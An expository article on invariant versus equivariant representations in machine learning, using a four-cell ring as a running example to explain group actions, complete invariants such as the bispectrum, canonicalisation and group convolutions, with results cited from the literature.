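# Invariant and equivariant representations: what each keeps, and which generalises better

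## What do "invariant" and "equivariant" mean?

A machine-learning model turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers, called a representation, which it uses to produce an answer. The numbers in the list are called features. Invariance and equivariance describe how a representation responds when the input changes in a regular way, such as when a picture rotates. A representation is invariant to rotation if it stays the same when the picture rotates. It is equivariant to rotation if it changes by a known rule that matches the rotation.

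Whether a system needs invariant or equivariant features depends on its task. A classifier should name a chair whichever way the chair faces, so it can ignore orientation. A robot hand needs the chair's orientation to choose the angle of its grip. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Split Invariant Equivariant Representations*, Garrido, Najman and LeCun (2023) rendered 52,472 three-dimensional objects from 55 classes, each at 50 random settings of rotation and colour, and tested features on both classifying the object and predicting its rotation. Features that were perfectly invariant to rotation could still allow perfect classification, but they would predict rotation no better than chance.

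The total energy of a molecule does not depend on the molecule's orientation, while the forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026, *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*). A model that predicts both should therefore be invariant in its energy predictions and equivariant in its force predictions.

### Groups, actions, orbits and poses

Both definitions start from a set of transformations that forms a group. This means that applying two of the transformations in a row always has the same effect as applying a single one from the set, that the set includes doing nothing, and that every transformation can be undone by one in the set. Rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Random crops, one of the most common ways to vary training images, do not, because no later transformation can restore the part of the image that a crop discarded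 (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning*).

A group action defines what each transformation does to a particular kind of object. The same group can act on many kinds, such as when quarter-turns rotate both small grey images and large colour ones. The result of applying transformation g to input x is usually written gx.

Let a ring of four cells hold x = (3,1,2,0), with the last cell next to the first. The transformations are the cyclic shifts. A shift by one moves every value one cell to the right and wraps the last value round to the front, giving (0,3,1,2). A shift by two followed by a shift by three is a shift by five, which on this ring is the same as a shift by one. A shift by three undoes a shift by one. Shifts therefore combine by adding their sizes and keeping the remainder after dividing by four. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde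 and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, show that quarter-turns combine in the same way, so the ring's shifts and the image's quarter-turns are the same group acting on different things.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. For x these are (3,1,2,0), (0,3,1,2), (2,0,3,1) and (1,2,0,3). The pose of an input is the transformation that takes a reference version to the version observed. With (3,1,2,0) as the reference, the pose of (2,0,3,1) is "shift by two". The reference is arbitrary, and choosing another would relabel every pose. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022) observe in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition* that, for rigid objects that can move and rotate, an orbit corresponds to a shape and the pose is that shape's position and orientation.

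Some inputs have no unique pose. A ring holding (3,1,3,1) looks the same after a shift by two, so "shift by two" and "no shift" describe its pose equally well. Similarly, a robot can't assign a unique orientation to a plain round stool. Marchetti and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every transformation except the one that does nothing changes every input.

### The definitions as formulas

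Write f for the map from inputs to representations. It is invariant if, for every transformation g in the group and every input x,

f(gx) = f(x).

It is equivariant if, again for every g and x,

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x).

Here ρ(g) is the rule, usually a matrix, that says what g does to a feature vector. It may depend on the transformation but not on the input. The rules must also combine as the transformations do, so that ρ(g₁g₂) = ρ(g₁)ρ(g₂). In words: transforming the input and then computing features gives the same result as computing features and then transforming those. (Mathematicians call ρ a "group representation", which has nothing to do with a model's representation of its input. The clash of terms is unfortunate and permanent.)

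On the ring, the sum of the cells is invariant because it is 6 for x and for every shifted version of x. The list of differences between neighbours is equivariant. Subtracting each cell from its right-hand neighbour, wrapping round at the end, gives (−2,1,−2,3) for x and (3,−2,1,−2) for the shifted input (0,3,1,2). The second list is the first shifted by one, so here ρ(g) is the same shift applied to the differences.

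Algebra shows that this holds for any list of numbers. Let P be the matrix that shifts a list by one, and I the matrix that leaves it unchanged. Taking differences is multiplication by D = P⁻¹ − I, since P⁻¹ moves each cell's right-hand neighbour into its place. P⁻¹ and I both commute with P, so DP = PD, which means that taking differences is equivariant to shifts.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) gives an equally short test for invariance. If repeating one transformation g generates the whole group, as repeating the shift by one does here, then a linear map W is invariant exactly when W(I − ρ(g)) = 0, where ρ(g) is now the matrix by which g acts on the input. For a single row of four weights on the ring, this means each weight must equal its neighbour, so every linear invariant with one output is a multiple of the sum of the inputs. Other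 invariants, such as the largest value or the sum of squares (14 for x), are all nonlinear.

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which ρ(g) is the identity for every g, so every invariant map is also equivariant. *Equivariant Contrastive Learning* (Dangovski, Jing and colleagues, 2021) calls invariance a "trivial instance" of equivariance. People who contrast the two properties nearly always mean non-trivial equivariance, where the features change when the input is transformed.

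Most symmetric networks combine the two properties. If h is equivariant and f is invariant to the transformation ρ(g) of h's features, then applying f after h gives an invariant result, because f(h(gx)) = f(ρ(g)h(x)) = f(h(x)). *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (Higgins, Racanière and Rezende, 2022) describes a stack of equivariant layers followed by one invariant step as a standard recipe. On the ring, taking differences, squaring them and adding them up gives 18 at every shift. If the first step is not equivariant, the result may change with the shift. For example, multiplying the four cells by 1, 2, 3 and 4 before summing gives 11 for x and 17 for its shifted version, even though the final sum is still invariant to shifts.

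Whether a map is equivariant also depends on how the group acts. The ReLU, a very common step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. It treats each cell of the ring separately, so it is equivariant to shifts. Lippmann and Hamprecht show that it is not equivariant when the numbers are instead the coordinates of an arrow that can rotate. Rotating the arrow (1,1) by half a circle gives (−1,−1), which the ReLU turns into (0,0). Applying the ReLU first leaves (1,1) unchanged, and the rotation then gives (−1,−1).

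### How much an equivariant map keeps

Equivariance alone does not guarantee that a map preserves information about its input. The identity map, which returns its input unchanged, is equivariant and keeps everything, but a map that returns 7 for every input is invariant, hence also equivariant, and keeps nothing.

Between these extremes, some maps are non-trivially equivariant but still lose a lot of information. Taking differences around the ring loses the overall level, so (8,6,7,5) and (3,1,2,0) give the same result. Taking the position of the largest value loses more. The position moves one cell whenever the input does, so it keeps the pose, but it discards almost everything else. For example, (9,0,0,5) and (3,1,2,0) both give "first cell".

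Marchetti and colleagues give conditions under which a representation loses no information about the input. They split the representation into an invariant part, which labels the orbit, and a part that records the pose. If different orbits always receive different labels (a "complete" invariant) and the equivariance equation holds exactly, the two parts together identify the input. On the ring, an orbit label plus a shift picks out one arrangement. A network that gave every orbit the same label would satisfy the equivariance equation just as well, so their training objective includes a term that pushes the labels of different inputs apart.

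The definition can also be too easy to meet. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, note that any representation from which one can recover the input has some rule for each transformation, because one can decode the features, transform the input and encode it again. Even an encrypted copy of the ring's four numbers would meet the definition. They therefore ask that the rule be simple, ideally linear, since the classifiers and layers that use the features are mostly simple. This is why ρ(g) is usually a matrix.

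### Three ways to obtain either property

A designer can build the symmetry into the architecture, so that equivariance holds for every input, even before training. This is called hard equivariance. For example, an unrestricted linear layer from four cells to four cells has 16 free weights, but a shift-equivariant one has only four, because every cell must apply the same weights to itself and to its neighbours one, two and three steps away. Group convolution extends this weight sharing to other groups.

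Canonicalisation gives a similar guarantee with an ordinary model. It first puts each input in a standard pose, for example by shifting the ring until its largest value comes first, and then passes the result to the model. Undoing the shift at the end gives an equivariant output. The guarantee depends on the choice of standard pose, which is ambiguous in this example if two values tie for largest.

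The second route leaves the network unrestricted and adds a term to the training loss that penalises any mismatch between f(gx) and ρ(g)f(x), or between f(gx) and f(x) if the aim is invariance. Lee and colleagues call the result soft equivariance. It holds approximately, and how closely depends on the strength of the penalty and on the data.

The third route, data augmentation, changes only the training set, by adding transformed copies of the inputs. If the target is invariant, all four versions of the ring receive the same label; if it is equivariant, the target shifts with the input. This works with any model and any group. Lippmann and Hamprecht caution that the model then has to learn the symmetry, so it is never exact and may fail on inputs unlike the training data. The number of copies also matters. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues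 (2026) trained a small Transformer, the architecture behind most current large models, to classify synthetic 3D shapes. A few augmented copies per shape were enough for translations, rotations and rescalings. Transformations that distort angles needed far more copies, and accuracy was still lower. Augmentation has nevertheless become more common in scientific work. The protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 had equivariance built in, but its successor, AlphaFold 3, relies on augmentation instead.

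Duan and Montúfar proved that the three routes lead to the same solution in a simplified setting: deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear steps, trained on squared error. If the training set contains every transformed copy, the best solution is the same as for a network with invariance built in. With a penalty, the best solution approaches that one as the penalty's strength grows without limit. Practical networks are nonlinear and are trained on only some of the copies, so the proof does not cover them, and experiments are needed to show whether the routes differ in practice.

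### Strict and loose uses of "equivariant"

Much of the experimental work on these questions comes from self-supervised learning, which trains a model on unlabelled data with a task made from the data itself. The most common version for images makes two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains the network to give both the same representation. A further term in the objective stops the network from giving every picture the same representation. Researchers then often judge the features with a linear probe, which means freezing the network and training a linear classifier on its features. A high score means that the information is present and a linear classifier can extract it, but a low score is harder to interpret because the information may still be there in a form the classifier can't use.

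In this literature "equivariant" often has a weaker meaning. Dangovski and colleagues trained networks to be invariant to some changes and also to predict which of the four quarter-turns the program had applied to a picture. They say this encourages equivariance but does not strictly enforce it. The extra task rewards features that carry information about the transformation, which are more accurately called "transformation-sensitive". Garrido and colleagues decline to call such methods equivariant at all, because nothing guarantees a rule linking the features of one view to those of another.

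The ring example supports the objection. Suppose the features are the first cell and the sum. For x = (3,1,2,0) they are (3,6), and over the three further shifts they become (0,6), (2,6) and (1,6). Someone who knows x can read the shift off the first feature, so the features are transformation-sensitive. Another ring, (3,0,1,2), also has features (3,6), but a shift by one changes them to (2,6), whereas the same shift changes those of x to (0,6). No ρ(g) can map (3,6) to both (0,6) and (2,6), so the features are not equivariant.

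To meet the stricter standard, Garrido and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict the features of one view from the transformation and the features of the other. This network learns ρ(g) from data, so the equation holds only as well as the training succeeds. The network makes it possible to compute a view's features without having the picture, which a merely sensitive representation does not.

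## What does an invariant representation discard?

An invariant representation always discards the pose of the input, because it gives every transformed version of an input the same features. It can also discard some of the structure that distinguishes one input from another, though this loss is avoidable. For example, the maximum of the ring (3,1,2,0) stays the same under shifts, but it also stays the same under many other changes, most of which produce a different object.

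### Pose: the unavoidable loss

Suppose a program picks an object at random, places its reference version on the ring, and shifts it by zero, one, two or three cells, each with equal probability whatever the object. If r is the reference version and g is the shift, the input is x = gr, and an invariant feature f satisfies f(x) = f(gr) = f(r). The feature depends only on the object, and the shift is independent of the object, so the shift is also independent of the feature. A classifier that receives only the feature therefore can't predict the shift correctly more than 25% of the time, however large it is or however much data it is trained on.

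Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019), in *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, give a general form of this argument. If the group leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged, then, given the value of a complete invariant, every version of the input in that orbit is equally likely. They also prove that, under the same assumption, a target that doesn't depend on the pose depends on the input only through the complete invariant, so discarding the pose loses no information about that target.

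An above-chance score on a pose test is weak evidence against invariance unless the experimenters randomised the poses separately from the objects. If the program leaves 70% of its objects unshifted, a classifier that always predicts "no shift" scores 70% without using any features. If the shift depends on the object, an invariant feature can reveal it indirectly. For example, if (3,1,2,0) always appears unshifted and (3,2,1,0) always appears shifted by two, any invariant that separates these two objects predicts their shifts perfectly.

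For numerical targets the loss has an exact size. An invariant model must give a single answer, c, for a whole orbit. If the target takes values t over that orbit, the average squared error is

mean of (t − c)² = variance of t + (mean of t − c)².

Under squared error, an invariant model's best prediction on an orbit is the mean of the target t, which leaves an error equal to the variance of t. For example, if the target is the number in the first cell, it takes the values 3, 0, 2 and 1 over the orbit of (3,1,2,0). These have mean 1.5 and variance 1.25, so no invariant model can have an average squared error below 1.25 on this orbit. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove for general groups and data distributions that an invariant model's expected squared error is at least the target's average variance within orbits, weighted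 by how often the data fall in each orbit.

The bound is large for targets that rotate with the input, such as the force on an atom. If a molecule is equally likely to appear in any of four orientations a quarter-turn apart, a force of length 1 in the plane of rotation averages to zero across them. The best invariant prediction is therefore zero, with a squared error of 1, which is no better than ignoring the molecule. For an equivariant model, the corresponding bound of Wang and colleagues uses the variance that remains after rotating each target back to the reference pose, so the bound is zero if the target rotates exactly with the input.

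With class labels, an invariant classifier does best by choosing the most common label in each orbit, and it gets the rest of the orbit wrong. With the four shifts as labels, this gives 25% again. Wang and colleagues tested the bound on printed digits, where an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9. They compared a standard convolutional network with one invariant to quarter-turns and flips. If inverted sixes were exactly nines, the invariant network could get only half of the sixes and nines right, and at most 90% of all digits. It scored 92.5% overall, with 63% on sixes and 76% on nines, while the standard network scored 96.6% overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that the invariant network exceeded the bound because an inverted 6 differs slightly from a 9 in some fonts, which would put the two in different orbits.

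### Structure: the avoidable loss

A complete invariant discards only the pose, but group pooling, the most common way to make a network invariant, discards much more. An equivariant network compares each of its filters, which are learned patterns, with the input in every pose. If the poses are the four quarter-turns, each filter gives four numbers, and turning the image shifts them cyclically. Group pooling replaces the four numbers with their maximum or average, usually once near the end of the network.

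The maximum and the average are invariant to shifts of the ring, but also to any other rearrangement of its values. The numbers 3, 1, 2 and 0 can be placed on the ring in 24 orders, which form six orbits of four under shifts. All six orbits have the same maximum and the same average, and (3,3,3,3) has the same maximum too. Keeping all the sorted values would distinguish these orbits from (3,3,3,3), but not from one another.

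The table compares several invariants on three rings that hold the same numbers. The ring (3,1,2,0) is (0,2,1,3) read backwards, so the two are mirror images. No ring in the table is a shift of another.

| Invariant | (3,1,2,0) | (3,2,1,0) | (0,2,1,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sorted values | 0,1,2,3 | 0,1,2,3 | 0,1,2,3 |
| Autocorrelation | 14,5,12,5 | 14,8,6,8 | 14,5,12,5 |
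| Triple correlation, entry (0,1) | 11 | 22 | 7 |

For each s from 0 to 3, the autocorrelation multiplies each cell by the cell s steps to its right and adds up the products. This records which numbers are neighbours, so it separates (3,1,2,0) from (3,2,1,0). But the product of two numbers is the same in either order, so the autocorrelation can't distinguish a ring from its mirror image.

The triple correlation multiplies three cells at a time:

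T(s₁,s₂) = sum over i of x(i) · x(i+s₁) · x(i+s₂).

Its entry (0,1) is the sum, over all cells, of the cell's square times its right-hand neighbour. For (3,1,2,0) this gives 9·1 + 1·2 + 4·0 + 0·3 = 11, and for the mirror image 0·2 + 4·1 + 1·3 + 9·0 = 7. The sum depends on the ring's direction because only one member of each pair is squared.

The definition works for any finite group. Let x assign a number to every transformation g, as the responses of one filter do. The group triple correlation is

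T(g₁,g₂) = sum over g of x(g) · x(gg₁) · x(gg₂).

Transforming x by h changes the arguments of the three factors from g, gg₁ and gg₂ to h⁻¹g, h⁻¹gg₁ and h⁻¹gg₂. As g runs through the whole group, so does h⁻¹g, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order and T doesn't change. For continuous groups, an integral replaces the sum.

Sanborn and Miolane (2023) point out in *A General Framework for Robust G-Invariance in G-Equivariant Networks* that no polynomial invariant of lower degree than the triple correlation is complete. On the ring, the sum has degree one and the autocorrelation degree two, and both give some different objects the same value. Keeping the extra information does not always take many numbers. The triple correlation on the ring has 16 entries but at most five distinct values, which for (3,1,2,0) are 36, 11, 30, 7 and 6.

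### When the triple correlation is complete

Completeness has a condition, which is easiest to state with the Fourier transform. For a ring (a,b,c,d), the transform rewrites the four cells as four coefficients:

- F₀ = a + b + c + d
- F₁ = (a − c) − i(b − d)
- F₂ = a − b + c − d
- F₃ = (a − c) + i(b − d)

The discrete Fourier coefficients of (3,1,2,0) are 6, 1 − i, 4 and 1 + i, where i is the square root of −1. A shift by one multiplies them by 1, −i, (−i)² and (−i)³, which can change their angles in the complex plane but not their sizes.

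The squared sizes, known as the power spectrum, are therefore invariant, and they carry the same information as the autocorrelation. The bispectrum also keeps the relations between the angles. It is the Fourier transform of the triple correlation, and on the ring it consists of the products

B(j,k) = F(j) · F(k) · F(j+k)*,

where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part and j+k wraps round after 3. A shift changes the angles of the three factors by amounts that cancel. For (3,1,2,0), B(1,1) is −8i, and for its mirror image it is 8i.

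One can rebuild the ring from these products one coefficient at a time. B(0,0) gives F₀, and B(0,1) then gives the size of F₁. The angle of F₁ is still undetermined, but because the cells hold real numbers, only four angles are possible, one for each shift. Choosing an angle means choosing a pose. Dividing B(1,1) by F₁² then gives F₂, which is real, so the star does not change it. Dividing B(1,2) by F₁F₂ gives F₃*, and reversing the sign of its imaginary part gives F₃. The divisions work only if no coefficient is zero.

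In *The bispectrum as a source of phase-sensitive invariants for Fourier descriptors* (2009), Kakarala proves the general result for compact groups, which include all finite groups and the rotations. If every Fourier coefficient of a signal is nonsingular, then any other signal with the same triple correlation is a transformed copy of it. Nonsingular means nonzero for the ring, and invertible for groups whose coefficients are matrices.

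Without the condition, completeness can fail. The rings (10,5,0,5) and (8,9,2,1) contain different numbers, so neither is a rotation of the other, yet they have the same triple-correlation entries: 1250, 750, 250, 750 and 250. F₂ is zero for both, since 10 − 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 and 8 − 9 + 2 − 1 = 0.

Sanborn and Miolane correctly argue that exact zeros have probability zero in noisy real data. But a coefficient can still be very small, and then the entries that separate the ring from its near-doubles differ only slightly, so noise may hide the difference.

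Kakarala gives two examples of what the angles add in practice. In the first, two 3D models of hands, mirror images of each other, had the same power spectrum to machine precision, although no rotation turns a left hand into a right one. Their bispectra differed by nearly 100% on the terms that change sign under reflection. The second was a retrieval test with 907 3D shapes, each randomly rotated and with 10% noise. The bispectrum identified the right shape 86% of the time and the power spectrum 75%. With a finer description of the shapes, the figures were 82% and 77%.

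### Complete invariants inside neural networks

Sanborn and Miolane replaced maximum pooling with the triple correlation in small networks made of one equivariant layer, the pooling step and an ordinary classifier. They matched parameter counts and averaged results over four training runs. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 96.5% under random rotations and from 92.2% to 93.1% under rotations and reflections. On ModelNet10, a dataset of 3D objects built from small cubes, it rose by 1.8 points for the 24 rotations of a cube and by 3.5 points for the 48 rotations and reflections. The gains are modest, and because the networks were deliberately simple, the results are weak evidence of how much the best systems would gain.

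In a second, more direct test of completeness, Sanborn and Miolane chose 100 digits as targets and optimised random images until the trained network gave them the same features as the targets. With the triple correlation, every image became a copy of its target, up to a transformation in the group. With maximum pooling, they found for every target an image that had matching features but did not resemble it. This failure to distinguish unrelated images is a different weakness from sensitivity to small changes in an image.

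The drawback is the storage and computation required. For a group of size n the triple correlation has on the order of n² entries, each a sum over n terms, while maximum pooling produces a single number. The reconstruction above used only four of the ring's 16 products, which suggests that the rest need not be stored. Mataigne, Mathe and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an algorithm for any finite group in *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion*. The algorithm computes some Fourier coefficients from others and keeps only the products it needs to do so. They proved that the result is complete, under the same condition on the coefficients, for all finite groups in which the order of transformations doesn't matter, for the rotations and reflections of regular polygons, and for the symmetries of the cube. The algorithm needs 4 matrices instead of 25 for the cube's 24 rotations,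 and 6 instead of 100 when reflections are included. The number of stored values grows in proportion to n rather than n².

Mataigne and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST and on EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters. The networks in each row have about the same number of parameters, and the figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and group | Filters | Average pooling | Maximum pooling | Selective bispectrum | Triple correlation |
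|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 8 rotations | 24 | 74 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Digits, 8 rotations with reflections | 4 | 60 | 78 | 93 | 96 |
| Letters, 8 rotations | 24 | 40 | 76 | 77 | 80 |
| Letters, 8 rotations with reflections | 20 | 38 | 71 | 74 | 79 |

Maximum pooling does worse than complete invariants when there are few filters, but catches up as the number of filters grows. With two filters, its accuracy on digits was below 60%, while the complete invariants stayed above 85%. One maximum carries little information, but the maxima from 24 filters can together separate most digits. The structure that pooling discards from each filter therefore matters less in a wide network, and a complete invariant is most useful when the network has to be small.

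The table also shows that equally complete invariants can differ in accuracy. The selective bispectrum preserves as much information as the triple correlation but scores one to five points lower. Mataigne and colleagues suspect that the triple correlation's redundant entries make classification easier. A complete invariant contains the information, but a classifier of limited size still has to extract it.

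The software library *bispectrum* (Mathe, Mataigne and colleagues, 2026) implements selective bispectra for seven group actions and came with larger tests. On PatchCamelyon, 327,000 small images of tissue labelled for metastatic cancer, bispectral pooling and maximum pooling performed about equally well. On OrganMNIST3D, 1,742 abdominal CT scans, the bispectrum reached 78.5%, compared with 73.6% for maximum pooling on the same network. The smallest bispectral network, with 0.46 million parameters, also beat the largest network with maximum pooling, which had 6 million.

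The advantage on the organ scans disappeared with 250 or fewer training examples, and at the largest network size it was not statistically significant. In 46 comparisons with baselines, the bispectrum was never significantly worse, although the tests on the tissue images used only three runs per method and were too weak to detect small differences. Mathe and colleagues speculate that the benefit grows with the size of the group. Maximum pooling keeps one value in eight for the tissue images, where the group is eight rotations, and one in 24 for the organ scans.

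The clearest measurement of structural loss in their paper comes from digits projected onto a sphere. A classifier that received the bispectrum reached 95.8% on rotated digits, and one that received only the power spectrum reached 77.7%. Making the second classifier 48 times larger raised it only to 80.1%, because no amount of processing can restore information that the invariant has removed. (For the sphere, Mathe and colleagues use a reduced version whose completeness they conjecture but have not proved. They rebuilt all 32 of their test signals from it.)

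The sphere experiment also supports the point about ease of use. With the full training set, a learned equivariant network scored 96.1%, about the same as the bispectrum, but with 100 training examples it led by 13 points. Later processing can also discard information that a complete invariant preserves. Applying a ReLU to the bispectrum before the first learned layer set every negative value to zero and lowered the score on the organ scans by four to five points.

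### Canonicalisation: storing the pose separately

Canonicalisation avoids both losses if one keeps the pose as well as the standard form. With the largest value first, the ring (2,0,3,1) has the standard form (3,1,2,0) and the pose "shift by two", which together recover the input exactly. The standard form alone is a complete invariant, without any condition on the Fourier coefficients. For example, it distinguishes (10,5,0,5), which is already in standard form, from (8,9,2,1), whose standard form is (9,2,1,8).

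Bloem-Reddy and Teh show why this works in general. Let τ(x) be the pose, chosen so that transforming the input by g changes the pose from τ(x) to gτ(x). Then the standard form τ(x)⁻¹x is a complete invariant. If b is any function at all, including an unrestricted neural network, then

f(x) = τ(x) · b(τ(x)⁻¹x)

is equivariant. The network b works only on standard forms, and the last step puts the pose back. For an invariant output, one leaves that step out.

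However, the standard form can jump when the ring changes only slightly. The rule "largest value first" leaves the ring (3, 0, 2.99, 1) unchanged. If the third cell increases by 0.02, the standard form becomes (3.01, 1, 3, 0), and the pose changes from "no shift" to "shift by two". A network that takes the standard form as input then receives very different values, and its output may jump too.

No cleverer rule can make the standard form change smoothly with the input. Suppose one did, and apply it to x = (3,1,2,0). It picks one of the four shifted versions, so it moves x by some number of cells, k. Now change x gradually into (0,3,1,2), the same ring shifted by one, by moving each cell's value steadily to its new value. The four shifted versions are all different at every moment, so a smooth rule can't jump from one to another and must keep moving the ring by k cells. At the end it therefore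 returns x moved by k + 1 cells. But the start and the end lie in the same orbit, so they must have the same standard form, and x moved by k cells is different from x moved by k + 1 cells.

Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, prove this kind of result for the groups that matter in applications. No continuous standard form exists for rotations of a point cloud with at least as many points as dimensions, or for reorderings of points in two or more dimensions. Continuous standard forms do exist in some other cases. One can sort a list of numbers whose order is irrelevant, or remove the position of a point cloud by subtracting the first point from all the others. Dym and colleagues also prove that a canonicalisation keeps every continuous model continuous only if it is continuous itself. *A Canonicalization Perspective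 on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) attributes the weak results of some existing methods to such discontinuities.

The triple correlation has no such jumps, because it consists of sums and products and so changes smoothly with the input. The jumps come from having to choose one pose for the input.

One remedy is to average the model's outputs over several standard forms, with weights that change smoothly. On the ring, two nearly equal maxima would each supply a standard form with a weight of about a half, and the smaller one's weight would fall to zero as the gap between them grew. Dym and colleagues call such schemes weighted frames and prove that suitable ones keep invariant models continuous. Weighted frames need far fewer versions of the input than averaging over the whole group, which would take 100! versions for 100 unordered points.

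They tried this on MNIST digits turned into clouds of 100 points in random order. A plain network with no invariance classified 25.5% correctly. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous standard form, raised accuracy to 85.6%. Their two weighted frames reached 88.4% and 88.7% when they averaged over 25 sampled versions of each test digit, but only about 75% with a single version. In this small test, discontinuity lowered accuracy by about three points, and avoiding it meant running the network many times per digit.

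## How does an equivariant network keep the transformation?

An equivariant network can compute one number per filter for each pose. Transforming the input moves these numbers to new positions without changing their values.

On the ring of four cells, the filter "this cell minus the next" has weights w = (1,−1,0,0). At the first cell of the input (3,1,2,0), it gives 3 − 1 = 2. Moving it round the ring one cell at a time gives −1, 2 and −3, so the full output is (2,−1,2,−3). Shifting the input by one cell, to (0,3,1,2), gives (−3,2,−1,2), which is the first output shifted by one cell. Features like this output, which hold one number for each transformation in the group, are called regular features.

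### The formula and its proof

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, turned this procedure into a network layer for groups other than shifts. Let x(h) be the input's value at transformation h. On the ring, h is the shift that takes the first cell to the cell in question. The group convolution of x with a filter w is

(x ⋆ w)(g) = sum over h of x(h) · w(g⁻¹h).

The term w(g⁻¹h) is the filter moved by g, so the output at g measures how well the input matches the moved filter. If g is the shift by one, the moved filter is (0,1,−1,0), and the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, as before.

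To prove equivariance, transform the input by u, so that its value at h becomes x(u⁻¹h). The output at g is then the sum over h of x(u⁻¹h) · w(g⁻¹h). Now write h as uk. As h runs through the whole group, so does k, and the sum becomes

sum over k of x(k) · w(g⁻¹uk) = sum over k of x(k) · w((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k) = (x ⋆ w)(u⁻¹g).

This is the original output transformed by u. The argument uses nothing about shifts except that they form a group.

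### Quarter-turns of an image

A two-by-two image behaves like the ring when its pixels are listed clockwise from the top left, so that (3,1,2,0) has 3 and 1 in its top row and 0 and 2 in its bottom row. A clockwise quarter-turn moves every value one place along the list. The filter "top left minus top right", applied in its four orientations, gives the same four numbers as before, and turning the image cycles them.

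In a larger image, the filter must also be applied at every position. Ordinary convolution does this but keeps the filter in one orientation, and Cohen and Welling show that it is therefore not equivariant to rotation. Rotating the image and then applying the filter gives the same result as applying the filter rotated in the opposite direction and then rotating the output. Using all four orientations of each filter solves this problem and produces four output maps, one per orientation.

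Suppose the first filter responds to edges that are bright on the left and dark on the right. After a clockwise quarter-turn of the image, each of these edges is bright at the top, so it appears in the map for the second orientation, at the turned position. Turning the image therefore turns every map and moves its contents to the map for the next orientation.

### What later layers must do

The second layer receives four maps for each first-layer filter, so its filters need weights for all four. To turn one of these filters, the layer turns each of its four patches of weights and moves each patch to the next map. For example, a filter for the top-left corner of a bright square combines an edge that is bright on the right with one that is bright below. Turned clockwise, it combines an edge that is bright below with one that is bright on the left, so it detects the top-right corner. The filter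 encodes the orientation of the two edges relative to each other, and the layer can detect that arrangement in all four orientations.

An activation function such as the ReLU preserves equivariance here because the group only moves numbers from place to place. Many layers also add a learned constant, called a bias, to their output, and all four orientations must share the same bias. Adding 1 to only the first number of the ring's output would give (3,−1,2,−3) for the original input and (−2,2,−1,2) for the shifted one, and neither is a shift of the other. The orientations must also share the learned scale and offset in batch normalisation, a step that standardises features during training.

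Shrinking the maps can also break equivariance. Many networks replace each pair of neighbouring values with the larger one. In a row of five, this covers the first four values and ignores the fifth, so (9,0,0,0,0) becomes (9,0). After a half-turn, the row is (0,0,0,0,9) and the result is (0,0), but an equivariant layer would give (0,9). *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (2023) shows that whether equivariance breaks depends on the height and width of the input. It also reports that networks with this flaw become less equivariant during training and generalise significantly worse to unseen symmetries than exactly equivariant networks.

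The network pools over the group at the end. Taking the maximum over the four orientations at each position gives a single map that turns with the image, which suits tasks such as outlining a tumour. Pooling over positions as well gives an invariant output for classification. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) uses this design for tissue images. Pooling over the group after every layer would also give an invariant network, but Cohen and Welling found that such a network made more errors on rotated digits than one that pooled only at the end.

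### Features that rotate like arrows

Regular features need a separate number for every rotation, which is impossible for a continuous group because it has infinitely many. Another family of networks uses features that change by known matrices when the input rotates. The simplest are scalars, which stay the same, and vectors, which turn with the input. I call these steerable features, although the literature often uses "steerable" for regular features too.

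A layer can produce an arrow from an ordinary image by using a filter whose weights are arrows. Suppose each weight is the arrow from the centre of the filter to the pixel it multiplies. If the four neighbours of a pixel hold 3 on the right, 1 above, 2 on the left and 0 below, the weighted sum is the arrow (3 − 2, 1 − 0) = (1,1). An anticlockwise quarter-turn of the image puts 3 above, 1 on the left, 2 below and 0 on the right. The sum is now (0 − 1, 3 − 2) = (−1,1), which is the first arrow after the same turn.

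Weiler and Cesa (2019), in *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs*, give the general condition. If the input features transform by ρ_in and the output features by ρ_out, the filter k must satisfy, for every rotation g and every position y,

k(gy) = ρ_out(g) k(y) ρ_in(g)⁻¹.

In the example the input is a scalar, so ρ_in is 1, and the condition requires the weight at the turned position to be the turned arrow. The condition fixes how a filter varies with angle but not how it varies with distance from the centre. The network learns the variation with distance by combining filters computed in advance.

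The two kinds of feature are closely related. The ring's four numbers 3, 1, 2 and 0 can be rewritten as their sum, 6, the arrow (1,1), and the alternating sum 3 − 1 + 2 − 0 = 4. Apart from a sign, these are the ring's Fourier coefficients. Under a shift by one, the sum stays the same, the arrow makes a quarter-turn, and the alternating sum changes sign. Weiler and Cesa show that a convolution layer can do the same things with either description, so the choice matters only for the network's other operations.

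Higher-order features turn faster than the input. A line without an arrowhead looks the same after a half-turn, so it can be described by a pair of numbers that rotates by twice the line's angle of rotation. In three dimensions a feature of order L has 2L + 1 numbers, so a scalar (order 0) has one, a vector (order 1) has three, and an order-2 feature has five.

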